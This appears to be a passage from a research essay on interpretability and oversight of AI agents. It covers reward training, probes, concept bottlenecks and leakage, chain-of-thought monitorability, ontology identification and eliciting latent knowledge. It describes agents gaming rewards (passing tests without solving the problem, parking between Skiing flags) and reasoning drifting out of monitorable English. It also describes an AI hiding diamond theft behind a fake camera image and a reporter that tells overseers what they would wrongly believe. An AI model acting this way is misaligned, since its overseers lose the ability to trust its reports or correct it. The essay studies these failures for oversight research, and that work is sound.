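where r is the answer's reward, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, m is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the correct answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. The algorithm makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

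At each training step, reward can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces occasionally. This is a reason to expect training to rely mostly on existing features, but many small steps could still add up to behaviour that the base model would almost never have produced.

Many models also go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate worked examples. If a stronger model wrote the examples, this is called distillation.

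### Steering the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason better without retraining them. They paired nine "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, with the base models they were made from. Four of the thinking models had learned from reward alone, four from distillation, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, from worked examples and then from reward.

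The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's activity, averaged over each sentence of its reasoning. They limited it to 5 to 15 features, so each had to cover a broad kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. A language model then named the features. For one of the thinking models, 14 of the 15 names matched labels that people had written.

For each feature, the researchers found a direction in the base model's activations that pushed it towards the tokens the thinking model would write. They then had the base model solve maths problems. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the thinking model's activity determined which direction to add. The measure of success was

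recovery = (steered base model − base model) / (thinking model − base model),

where each term is the percentage of problems solved. These are the results on one set of problems, MATH500, for three thinking models of the same size:

| Thinking model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Thinking model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reward | 61% | 82% | 96% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61% | 66% | 98% | 15% |
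| QwQ-32B | Both | 61% | 66% | 98% | 14% |

Across three problem sets, recovery averaged 76% for the four reward-trained models and 11% for the other five. In the reward-trained pairs, the researchers steered only about 5–12% of the tokens. Steering in random directions of the same size made the base model worse, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model alone.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, while distillation changes the ways of reasoning themselves. They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could instead mean their method failed to find the right directions. Recovery for the two largest reward-trained models was also below the reward-trained average on the two harder sets of problems, at only 49–60%, so up to about half of what they gained from reward remains unexplained.

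A simpler experiment uses only the models' outputs. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a small base model write solutions to 120 competition problems. Whenever the base model and the reward-trained model differed on the most likely next token, the researchers used the reward-trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions. On an average attempt, the base model alone solved 10.0% of the problems, the reward-trained model 19.3%, and the combination 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the reward-trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%.

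These results show that the base model can do most of the reasoning, but they don't rule out new features in the reward-trained model. In both experiments, the reward-trained model still helped decide when to intervene and what to do. A chess amateur who got a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25, always when it mattered, would play much better, but that wouldn't show that amateurs already understand what grandmasters do. A reward-trained model might have a new feature for "this count probably includes some cases twice", and in these experiments that feature would show up only as well-timed interventions.

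### Matching features before and after reward

Researchers can look for new features directly by training a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activity with a single list of features. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used one to compare a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a version trained by reward to call tools, such as a function that splits a list. In a typical version of their crosscoder, 819 features could describe only the reward-trained model, another 819 only the base model, and 6,554 both.

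Some features were reserved for the reward-trained model. Those that best distinguished tool use from ordinary text mostly responded to the format of a tool call and the instructions around it. Turning up one of them increased the share of prompts on which the model named a suitable tool by 65 percentage points. The test used only 40 prompts, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 82 points.

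The feature's meaning is less clear. In one example, the model originally replied that the user's request was unclear. With the feature turned up, it invented a request to split a list of numbers and called the right tool for it. The scoring counted this as a success because the model had named one of the available tools. "Produce a tool call" may therefore be a better name for the feature than "a tool would help here".

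The names for such features also varied in quality. The researchers had a language model use each name to tell texts that activated the feature from an equal number of random texts, and a name passed if the model was at least 80% accurate. Of the names for the ten features that best distinguished tool use, four passed and two scored 50%, the same as guessing.

There are good reasons to doubt that reward created these features. The division into three groups was built into the crosscoder. When the researchers trained a crosscoder without this division, the features most strongly associated with the reward-trained model no longer formed a separate cluster. Passing the base model's activity through a crosscoder, with no further training, also led the base model to name a suitable tool in 6.8% of cases, up from none, though it never produced the required format. Shportko and colleagues say they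 do not claim that the base model could not use tools. The safest reading is that reward made the model much more likely to use a particular format, and that some of its features became specialised for this.

### Why few changed weights need not mean few changed concepts

Another approach is to count how many of the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, change during training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that 68.5–96% of weights stayed the same during reward training, compared with 6–15% during supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model that went straight from pretraining to reward training, 86% of weights stayed the same.

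Rounding is part of the reason most stored weights stay the same at each step of reward training. These models usually store weights in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reward training is about 0.000003. The stored number would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction. In the paper's experiments, each training step computed changes to about 99% of the weights, but about 99% of the stored weights stayed the same.

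In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the changes with a method better suited to this format and found that 36–92% of weights stayed the same. Most of the apparent stability disappeared when they used larger steps. The two lowest figures came from models trained on a mixture of maths, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the share of changed weights grows as reward training continues.

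Even an accurate count would reveal little about concepts. Take a unit in a Pong agent that computes

f = w₁ × (height of ball) + w₂ × (height of opponent's paddle).

If training changes w₁ from 0 to 1 and w₂ from 1 to 0, a feature for the opponent's paddle becomes a feature for the ball, even though 99.9998% of the weights in a million-weight network stay the same. Doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it changes many weights, but it doesn't change what the network computes if the units are simple ones like those in the probing example.

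Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes in language models are spread across nearly every layer. The matrices of changes were almost *full rank*, which means that they can alter a layer's response to almost any pattern of input. A matrix of changes can be full rank even if very few weights change. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights, changing only the 1,000 on the diagonal is enough to affect the response to every possible input. The absolute number of changed weights is also large. If 23% of the weights change in a model with 7 billion, that is 1.6 billion weights.

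The weight studies therefore don't settle whether reward creates concepts, but they make it less likely that reward training rebuilds the network from scratch. Zhu and colleagues found that reward training preserved the main structure of the pretrained weight matrices better than supervised fine-tuning did, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' results.

### Probing for success and failure

If a language-model agent has an internal sign that a task is going wrong, an overseer could use it as a warning. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in Llama-2-7B, an older language model they had fine-tuned to carry out simple experiments in ScienceWorld and household tasks in ALFWorld, both text-based simulations. In one task, the model had to put a roll of toilet paper next to the toilet. It sensibly searched the shelves first, but then acted as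 if the roll were in a drawer that did not exist.

A final score doesn't show which step went wrong. The researchers therefore had the agent continue from each step several times and averaged the final rewards:

r̂ₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ (final reward of continuation i).

This is an estimate of value, the same quantity that DQN learns to predict in Pong. They labelled steps with clearly high estimates as successes and steps with clearly low estimates as failures, using a statistical method designed to keep each kind of labelling error below 10%. They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the agent's activity at each step.

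In ScienceWorld, the probes were 83–100% accurate on familiar kinds of task and 50–100% accurate on new ones. In ALFWorld, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95% and was highest at the earliest step tested. The tests may have been small, since every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect with 20 cases per step. The main results also don't compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the text of the episode. If the simulation has just replied that there is no such drawer, the text already shows that the task is going badly, and a probe may be detecting little more than that.

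This agent learned by imitating expert examples, not from reward, so the results can't show how reward training affects an agent's representation of success. Adding the "success" direction at one early step improved its performance by only 1.1%.

### When the written reasoning stops looking like English

Unlike game agents, language-model agents write out their reasoning before acting, in what is called a *chain of thought*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes this as a unique opportunity for safety, because people can check the reasoning for signs of bad intent. The researchers also warn that it may be fragile. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing in reward training requires the reasoning to stay in normal English.

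There is some evidence that agents that start from human language do not always keep the usual meanings of words. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) summarises a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen, who reads models' reasoning for the safety organisation Apollo Research. Schoen reported that words such as "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" became much more frequent during training. One model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a maths problem and then carried on with it. Schoen estimated that such words had something like their usual meaning about a third of the time, and were otherwise too vague to interpret.

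That estimate is one expert's impression and covers only a few strange words in the reasoning. Some of the words may have a regular use that a reader can learn. For example, Schoen noticed that "craft" often marked the move from private reasoning to the answer for the user, as in "let's craft message to final".

It isn't known whether the strange words help the model. They might be a useful shorthand, or harmless habits that training never removed. Schoen's explanation, that models have plenty of spare room in their reasoning and nothing pushes them towards standard English, is compatible with both. Researchers could test this by replacing the strange words with plain paraphrases as the model writes, and separately by deleting them, to see whether the model solves fewer problems. Such tests are needed because a word's meaning may not show whether it helps. "Alright" has no information about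 the problem, yet it improved the small base model's score by about a third. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which suppressing words such as "Wait" made answers shorter but no less accurate, so words that look like careful reflection may contribute little to accuracy.

OpenAI's assessments have become more pessimistic. In a study of whether models can control their reasoning, OpenAI described that reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, predicts that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. Better pretraining and some design changes help a model solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Reward training, and training on text written by other models, can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning looks like.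 OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, and neither measures how readable the text is.

The readability of a model's text also doesn't show whether its internal features are familiar to people. A model might write "illusions" whenever an ordinary feature for "check this assumption" is active, so the text is obscure even though people share the concept. Another model might explain in perfect English why it chose a supplier but leave out a feature that the choice depended on. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record the model's internal activity as it writes the strange word, compare it with the activity during similar steps in plain English, and then change the suspected feature to see whether the next step changes.

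### What carries over from game agents

Like the mice and pigeons, but unlike DQN and AlphaZero, a language model has already learned from other experience when its reward training begins. Zhu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that this earlier learning helps determine which weights reward training can easily change. Separate reward-training runs from the same pretrained model tended to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. When the researchers rotated the model's internal coordinates without altering its output, the overlap disappeared.

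This makes a language-model agent less likely than a game agent to lack a human concept. A dishwashing robot built on a language model, for example, was probably trained on text about antiques, and a short period of reward training may leave that knowledge in place. But if the difference between an antique teacup and a cheap mug never affects the robot's reward, the reward training doesn't encourage it to treat them differently. It may then handle the teacup roughly even though it can describe what makes the teacup valuable.

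The findings about shortcuts apply better to these agents because they depend on what the reward distinguishes, not on where the features came from. An agent rewarded whenever a program's tests pass can learn to satisfy the tests without solving the user's problem, just as the Pong agents learned to follow the opponent's paddle. Pretraining gives the agent more human concepts to use, but also more possible shortcuts.

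These findings may not hold under heavier reward training. The studies that compared features and steering before and after training used open models with at most 32 billion weights, trained mostly on maths or on a single kind of tool use. An agent trained for far longer on rewards in many environments has had more opportunity to form features of its own, so its developer should repeat the comparison as training continues.

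## What oversight loses when concepts differ, and how to build them in

To oversee an agent, a person has to notice its mistakes and get it to stop making them. Both are harder if the agent and the person use different categories. The owner of the dishwashing robot, for example, wants it to be especially careful with antiques, but in training it lost reward only when something broke, so it learned to be gentle with thin china.

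### What each mismatch costs

Suppose an engineer trains a probe to detect antiques from the robot's activations, and connects it to an alarm that sounds when the robot grips an antique too hard. The kitchen has 100 dishes. Twenty are antiques, of which 18 are thin china and two are pewter tankards. Four of the 80 modern dishes are also thin china. If the probe actually detects thin china, it still classifies 94 of the 100 dishes correctly. But it misses both tankards, and since those are the only antiques the robot grips too hard, the alarm never sounds.

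That is a failure of readout. Now suppose the probe does detect antiques, but the robot still chooses its grip by thickness, which is a failure of use. A display that explains the robot's actions shows "antique" whenever the robot picks up a teacup, so the owner believes the robot is being careful for the right reason. After it dents a tankard, the owner shows it more pictures of old pewter. The robot gets better at recognising pewter but still dents it. Importance maps similarly misled researchers in Pong, where they highlighted the ball for agents that relied on the opponent's paddle.

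Coverage matters most when the owner gives an instruction, such as "wash the antiques by hand". If the robot's category is "old-looking dishes", it will hand-wash a new plate with a Victorian pattern and put a plain white bowl from 1780 in the dishwasher. Repeating the instruction won't help, because the instruction was correct and the robot followed it using its own category.

When the robot's representational geometry differs from its owner's, corrections spread to the wrong objects. If the owner penalises the robot for denting an antique tankard, it should also learn to be careful with other antiques, such as a carved wooden bowl. But if it represents the tankard as most similar to a saucepan, it may start treating saucepans gently and keep scraping the bowl. The owner might then have to correct it one object at a time.

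### When the evaluator misjudges what happened

In the examples so far, the owner knew what the robot did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a case where the evaluators did not. People watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the learning algorithm had accounted for what they believed, it could have treated their praise as praise for grasping.

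Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features. Let λᵢ be how much of feature i was present in what the agent did, bᵢ how much of it the evaluator believes was present, and Rᵢ how much the evaluator likes it. Then

true value = Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ and feedback = Σᵢ bᵢRᵢ.

The learner knows the λs, the bs and the feedback, and has to work out the Rs. Suppose the robot washes two antique teacups and cracks both, but the owner notices only one of the cracks:

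| Teacup | What happened | What the owner believes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean, cracked | Clean | 1 |
| B | Clean, cracked | Clean, cracked | −4 |

Feedback on identical outcomes looks contradictory to a learner that ignores the owner's beliefs. If the learner models those beliefs, it can conclude from A that a clean cup is worth 1, and from B that a clean cup with a crack is worth −4, so a crack must be worth −5. It can then tell that A was also a bad result, even though the owner, who hasn't seen the crack, praised it.

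Without teacup B, the feedback would contain no information about cracks, and the learner could not rule out that the owner likes them. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. In their example, an evaluator misses a security flaw in a program, and the feedback is compatible with a goal that rewards security flaws. Adding one program in which the evaluator spots the flaw resolves the ambiguity. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations the evaluator has believed in at some point. This can happen even if the evaluator is wrong quite often, as long as the learner knows how the evaluator's beliefs differ from the truth.

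A learner is unlikely to know exactly which features a person thinks in, but Lang and Forré prove that it doesn't always need to. It can use its own features if a weighted sum turns them into the person's and the same weights turn its model of the person's beliefs into the real beliefs. For example, the robot might have separate features for chips and cracks, while the owner thinks only of "damage", which is the sum of the two. The robot must also predict that the owner will see a chip on the rim but not a crack under the glaze.

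But finer features can require more feedback. If the owner has objected only to chips, a learner that uses "damage" needs nothing further, while one that separates chips from cracks still can't tell whether cracks matter. Prior knowledge can help. In a small grid world where the evaluator sees a hand and a button only from below, the learner could recover the goal only if it assumed that rotating or reflecting the scene didn't change the scene's value.

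Lang and Forré suggest taking the learner's features from the activations of a large pretrained model, and prompting or fine-tuning that model to represent what a typical evaluator would believe. They call matching the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, since a model can answer like a person without representing things internally as that person does. They report no experiments. The proofs also require an accurate model of the evaluator's mistakes. If the learner wrongly assumed that the owner had noticed the crack in teacup A, it would again misread the praise. Developers can already use one part of the idea by showing evaluators some cases where a usually hidden fault is easy to spot.

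### Agents that must decide with named concepts

Another approach is to make the agent use human concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces it to decide using only a set of named concepts. The agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which exposed the shortcut in Pong, have two such layers and choose an action in three steps:

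1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, position, previous position and colour.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network, trained by reward, chooses an action from these numbers. After training, the researchers convert it into a decision tree.

A person can read the path through the tree for any move. In Skiing, for example, the agent steered right because its horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels. A person can also correct the agent by deleting an object, property, relation or action, or by adding a reward calculated from the concepts. Here are the average scores in five of the nine games Delfosse and colleagues tested:

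| Game | Ordinary deep agent | Concept agent | Concept agent with human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |

The concept agents did about as well as the deep agents or better in all nine games, so using named concepts did not hurt performance much here. The comparison may overstate the concept agents' relative performance in some games. For example, the researchers' own deep agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo on an older version of the environment. Guidance helped a lot in some games but lowered the score in Boxing.

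Correct concepts don't guarantee a correct reward. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them and collect the reward. They fixed this by also rewarding speed. In Kangaroo, the agent reached the joey with the help of an extra reward for moving left on some floors, right on others, and upwards, so whoever wrote that reward had to know the route already.

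The agents also had unusually accurate object data, because the object extractor read it almost perfectly from the game's memory. When the researchers simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo, but they tested this on the neural networks rather than the decision trees. The concepts also leave out things that matter in some games, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

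A dishwashing robot of this kind would let its owner see that its grip depended on the thickness of the dish. A bottleneck makes such a shortcut easier to find and remove, but it does not stop the robot from learning it.

### Choosing the concepts

Someone has to decide which concepts go on the list. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice using the theory of state abstraction. They start with a large bank of yes-or-no concepts and an agent that has already learned the task without them. For any two states s and t, they measure how much the values of the actions differ:

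D(s, t) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)|,

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. Two states with a large D should not look identical in terms of the chosen concepts. If ε is the largest D between any two states that do look identical, an agent that makes the best use of the concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. This guarantee is very loose. With γ at 0.99, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 200, while the whole range of scores in Pong is only 42.

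In the experiments, the researchers compared their method with three simpler ones, letting each choose a quarter of the available concepts. The simpler methods chose concepts at random, chose the concepts that vary most, or greedily added, one at a time, the concepts that best explain the action values. When the agent received the true values of the concepts, the new method beat the best alternative in four of five environments, by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world with a locked door and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. When a neural network had to predict the concepts from the screen, the new method was the best or close to it in all four environments tested, including Pong.

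Raman and colleagues also simulated a person correcting a random half of the concept predictions in partly trained agents. Agents with the selected concepts still scored highest, but much of their lead came from starting with better concepts. In CartPole, correcting half the predictions raised the score by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

In a test on bird photographs, the method chose the same 112 of 312 concepts that earlier researchers had picked by hand. Simply choosing the concepts that vary most gave the same list, so the match is weaker support for the method than it seems.

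The more basic problem for an overseer is that the criterion favours only distinctions the reward depends on. It gives no reason to put "antique" on the robot's list, so the owner would have to add the concept by hand or change the reward first.

### When other information gets through

A layer of named concepts can also carry information beyond what the names describe, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the robot's layer has one concept, "antique", scored between 0 and 1, and it gives antique teacups 0.98 and antique tankards 0.92. Both scores correctly indicate an antique, but the next layer can learn to choose a gentle grip only when the score is above 0.95. The robot is then choosing its grip by thickness again, even though its only named concept is "antique". Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would prevent this. Raman and colleagues kept the unrounded scores because they preserve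 more information, but this makes leakage possible.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega trace the problem to training, which requires each part of the layer to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding anything else. They added a penalty for extra information. For one set of images, they deliberately chose concepts that reveal little about an object's shape, yet an ordinary concept bottleneck model still identified the shape 99.9% of the time. Under the strictest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, although the model still predicted every concept perfectly. Almost all of the original performance had therefore come from information outside the named concepts. With a more informative list of concepts, for identifying birds, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

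Leakage can also undermine human corrections. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model sometimes increased its errors, probably because overwriting a concept's score also erases the extra information stored in it.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that a model can perform well and predict concepts accurately but still leak information. That paper measures leakage by training two simple classifiers to predict the final answer, one from the true concepts and one from the model's version of them. If the model's version gives better predictions, it must contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two other tests. Without leakage, shuffling the concepts should reduce the model to guessing, and replacing its concept scores with the true values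 should not make it less accurate. One popular design, which doesn't need people to label the concepts, leaked strongly.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a strict bottleneck therefore has to be inaccurate. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a strict model was 47.6% accurate, while a model with the same concepts and 500 extra unnamed units was 73.3% accurate. The second model also responded well to corrections, because its training included cases where it received the true concepts and still had to give the right answer. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs, about as many as two strict models shared with each other.

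This argument works well for a bird classifier, and it shows that a model can have leakage and still be correctable. It is less reassuring for an agent that might have learned a shortcut, because five hundred unnamed units are more than enough to store the height of an opponent's paddle. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, and that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, though one that affects all neural networks.

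### Do human-like representations make learning safer?

A developer could also try to match the overall geometry of human judgements without naming any concepts. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether this helps an agent learn what people approve of without doing too much harm while it learns.

Researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a coin from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and difficulty, and other people rated how similar the actions were to one another. An agent then repeatedly chose one of ten available actions and received the human rating, plus some noise, as its reward. It had 1,000 choices in which to learn about 25 of the actions. The researchers then stopped the learning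 and tested the agent on the other 25.

Each agent could learn which actions were good, but the similarities it used between actions were fixed in a table taken from one of 20 language models. The robot scolded about a tankard is in the same situation, since it has to decide what else the scolding applies to. Wynn and colleagues compared each table with the human one by rank correlation, as in RSA, and recorded the agent's average reward and how often it chose actions rated below 50.

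Agents with more human-like similarities generally did better. For morality, the correlation between human-likeness and average reward was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on new actions. For eight of the other nine scales, the correlation on new actions was between 0.23 and 0.61. Human-like similarities did not help on the ninth, difficulty, perhaps because what people find difficult varies so much. Similarities between familiar and new actions mattered more than those among familiar actions, as the researchers had predicted from their mathematical analysis.

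The evidence on safety during learning is more mixed. On four scales, including morality, agents with more human-like similarities chose slightly more bad actions while learning. The researchers found that the additional bad choices were mostly rated just below 50, and that these agents chose far fewer very bad actions. That may well be the better outcome, but it depends on how low a rating must be for an action to count as unacceptable.

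The 20 language models differ in many ways, so a correlation across them can't establish that human-likeness improved performance, but two other results support that conclusion. Gradually blending each model's similarities with the human ones improved performance. And an agent that used the human similarities made about 38 immoral choices in 1,000, compared with 594 for an agent that judged actions by the length of their descriptions. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based agent did better during learning. Human-like representations are therefore useful for learning human values, but not for every task.

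The experiment was still much simpler than the conditions a working agent would face. It used 50 short descriptions and no consequences that unfold over time, and its raters were all English-speaking internet users in the United States. When the researchers had nine language models choose the actions directly, most made less than one immoral choice on average, and the correlation between human-likeness and reward was only 0.1. The task was too easy for these models to show whether more human-like representations would help modern agents.

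### Build the concepts in, or translate afterwards?

The alternative to building in human concepts is to let the agent learn its own features and translate them into human terms later. This preserves the agent's performance and allows useful concepts that people don't have yet, such as those the grandmasters studied in AlphaZero, which a strict bottleneck would have excluded. But the overseer then depends on the translation, and names such as "exchange of queens" can fit a feature badly. The overseer may also need to repeat the translation as training continues.

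Building in concepts works best where people can list nearly everything that matters and a program can detect it reliably. Atari games mostly meet those conditions, but a kitchen probably doesn't and the web certainly doesn't. In those settings, a strict bottleneck would leave out too much, and a loose one would provide less assurance than its labels suggest.

A developer doesn't have to choose one approach for the whole agent. The robot's owner could keep a list of antiques, and the engineer could give the robot an input that shows whether a dish is on the list, along with a penalty for handling listed dishes roughly. The rest of the network could learn its own features for washing up. People would then have to define only the distinction they care about, and the penalty would give the robot an incentive to use it. The engineer would still need to check that the robot uses the distinction,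 by giving it a listed tankard and an unlisted cup of thin china and measuring its grip on each. The list also wouldn't protect an heirloom the owner forgot to include.

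## Translating an agent's ontology into human terms

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world, and that set can change as the agent learns. *Ontology identification* means finding the parts of the agent's model that correspond to the things people care about, and maintaining that correspondence when the model changes. An engineer who has found the dishwashing robot's feature for antiques may have to find it again after the robot learns more about pottery.

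### An agent told to make diamond

The standard example is an agent told to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond seems a good choice because it has a precise chemical definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about their parts. In the agent's model, every atom is an object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The programmers write a goal that counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. Later experiments show that atoms have parts. The agent's best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6, so the count is zero whatever the agent does.

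A chemist would say that carbon atoms had always had six protons in their nuclei, and carry on. Nothing in the agent's goal requires it to do the same. It might do something stranger if the programmers had let it consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such world that fits the new experiments could be one where a giant computer made of indivisible atoms simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside the simulation, and it isn't clear what it would do in ours.

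Defining the goal by what the camera shows doesn't help, because the agent could hold a picture of diamonds in front of the lens. The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but only if it can still identify them in its new model. Even a sensible redefinition leaves some choices open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Whether a carbon-14 diamond counts depends on why anyone wanted diamonds.

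New physics is an extreme case. A learning agent would probably change how it represents diamond long before it discovered new physics, just because it had found a more efficient representation.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis and offers a partial solution. Let U₀(t) be the value of state t in the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each state s of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The new values are then

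U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U₀(t).

To choose φ, he adds a second map in the other direction and adapts bisimulation. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give something close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match. A search program adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

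De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, it can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and matched the new middle square about equally with the two old middle squares. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other square had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

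That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of about 0.5. But if the purpose of that goal was to reach a light switch beside the second square, standing in the middle is worth nothing, and the structure of the two models doesn't contain any information about that purpose.

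De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

In his *Concept Safety* posts, Sotala suggested using reward to guide the translation. When a new dimension appears, the agent should reclassify its old concepts in whichever way brings the most reward, as defined over its old model. His human example is landownership, which needed no rule about height until there were aeroplanes. He guessed that people then reasoned from what they already valued. A plane high overhead did the landowner no harm, and asking every landowner's permission would have made flying impossible. Similarly, a physicist who learns that location is not fundamental in quantum mechanics doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because everything they value still depends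 on ordinary location.

Suppose the dishwashing robot loses reward for visible damage, and then gets a sensor that detects tiny cracks under the glaze. Under Sotala's rule, "damaged" should include these cracks if treating them as damage prevents visible breakages that would reduce the robot's reward. If the cups break years later in someone else's hands, the rule gives no reason to count the cracks as damage, though the owner surely would. The rule therefore carries over any omissions in the old reward. One of Sotala's readers objected that the proposal shifts the difficulty to choosing the right reward while the agent's model is still poor. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem, and he had no rigorous version of the proposal.

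### A predictor and its reporter

De Blanc could write out both of his models by hand. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what to do when the model is a large network that nobody designed. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

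In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its *predictor* uses the camera's recent pictures and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system tries many sequences in the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, and one might end with the diamond gone and a screen in front of the camera showing it still in place. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict that video, so it contains information that would change people's minds about the plan.

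The obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can reliably label training examples only in cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels perfectly. A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports where it is. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and actions, and reports that.

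| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens, crookedly | Diamond, with the edge of a photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and installs a perfect fake image | Diamond | No | Yes |

The first three cases can be in the training data, and both reporters get them right, so training gives no clear reason to prefer the translator. The fourth case matters because the reporters answer it differently, but people can't label it correctly. If someone mistakenly included it with the label "yes", training would favour the human simulator.

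Ordinary probes have the same weakness. A probe trained on the owner's labels for antiques might detect a dish's age from the robot's activations, or it might detect whatever makes the owner think a dish is old. We could tell which only by testing the probe on a fake that would fool the owner.

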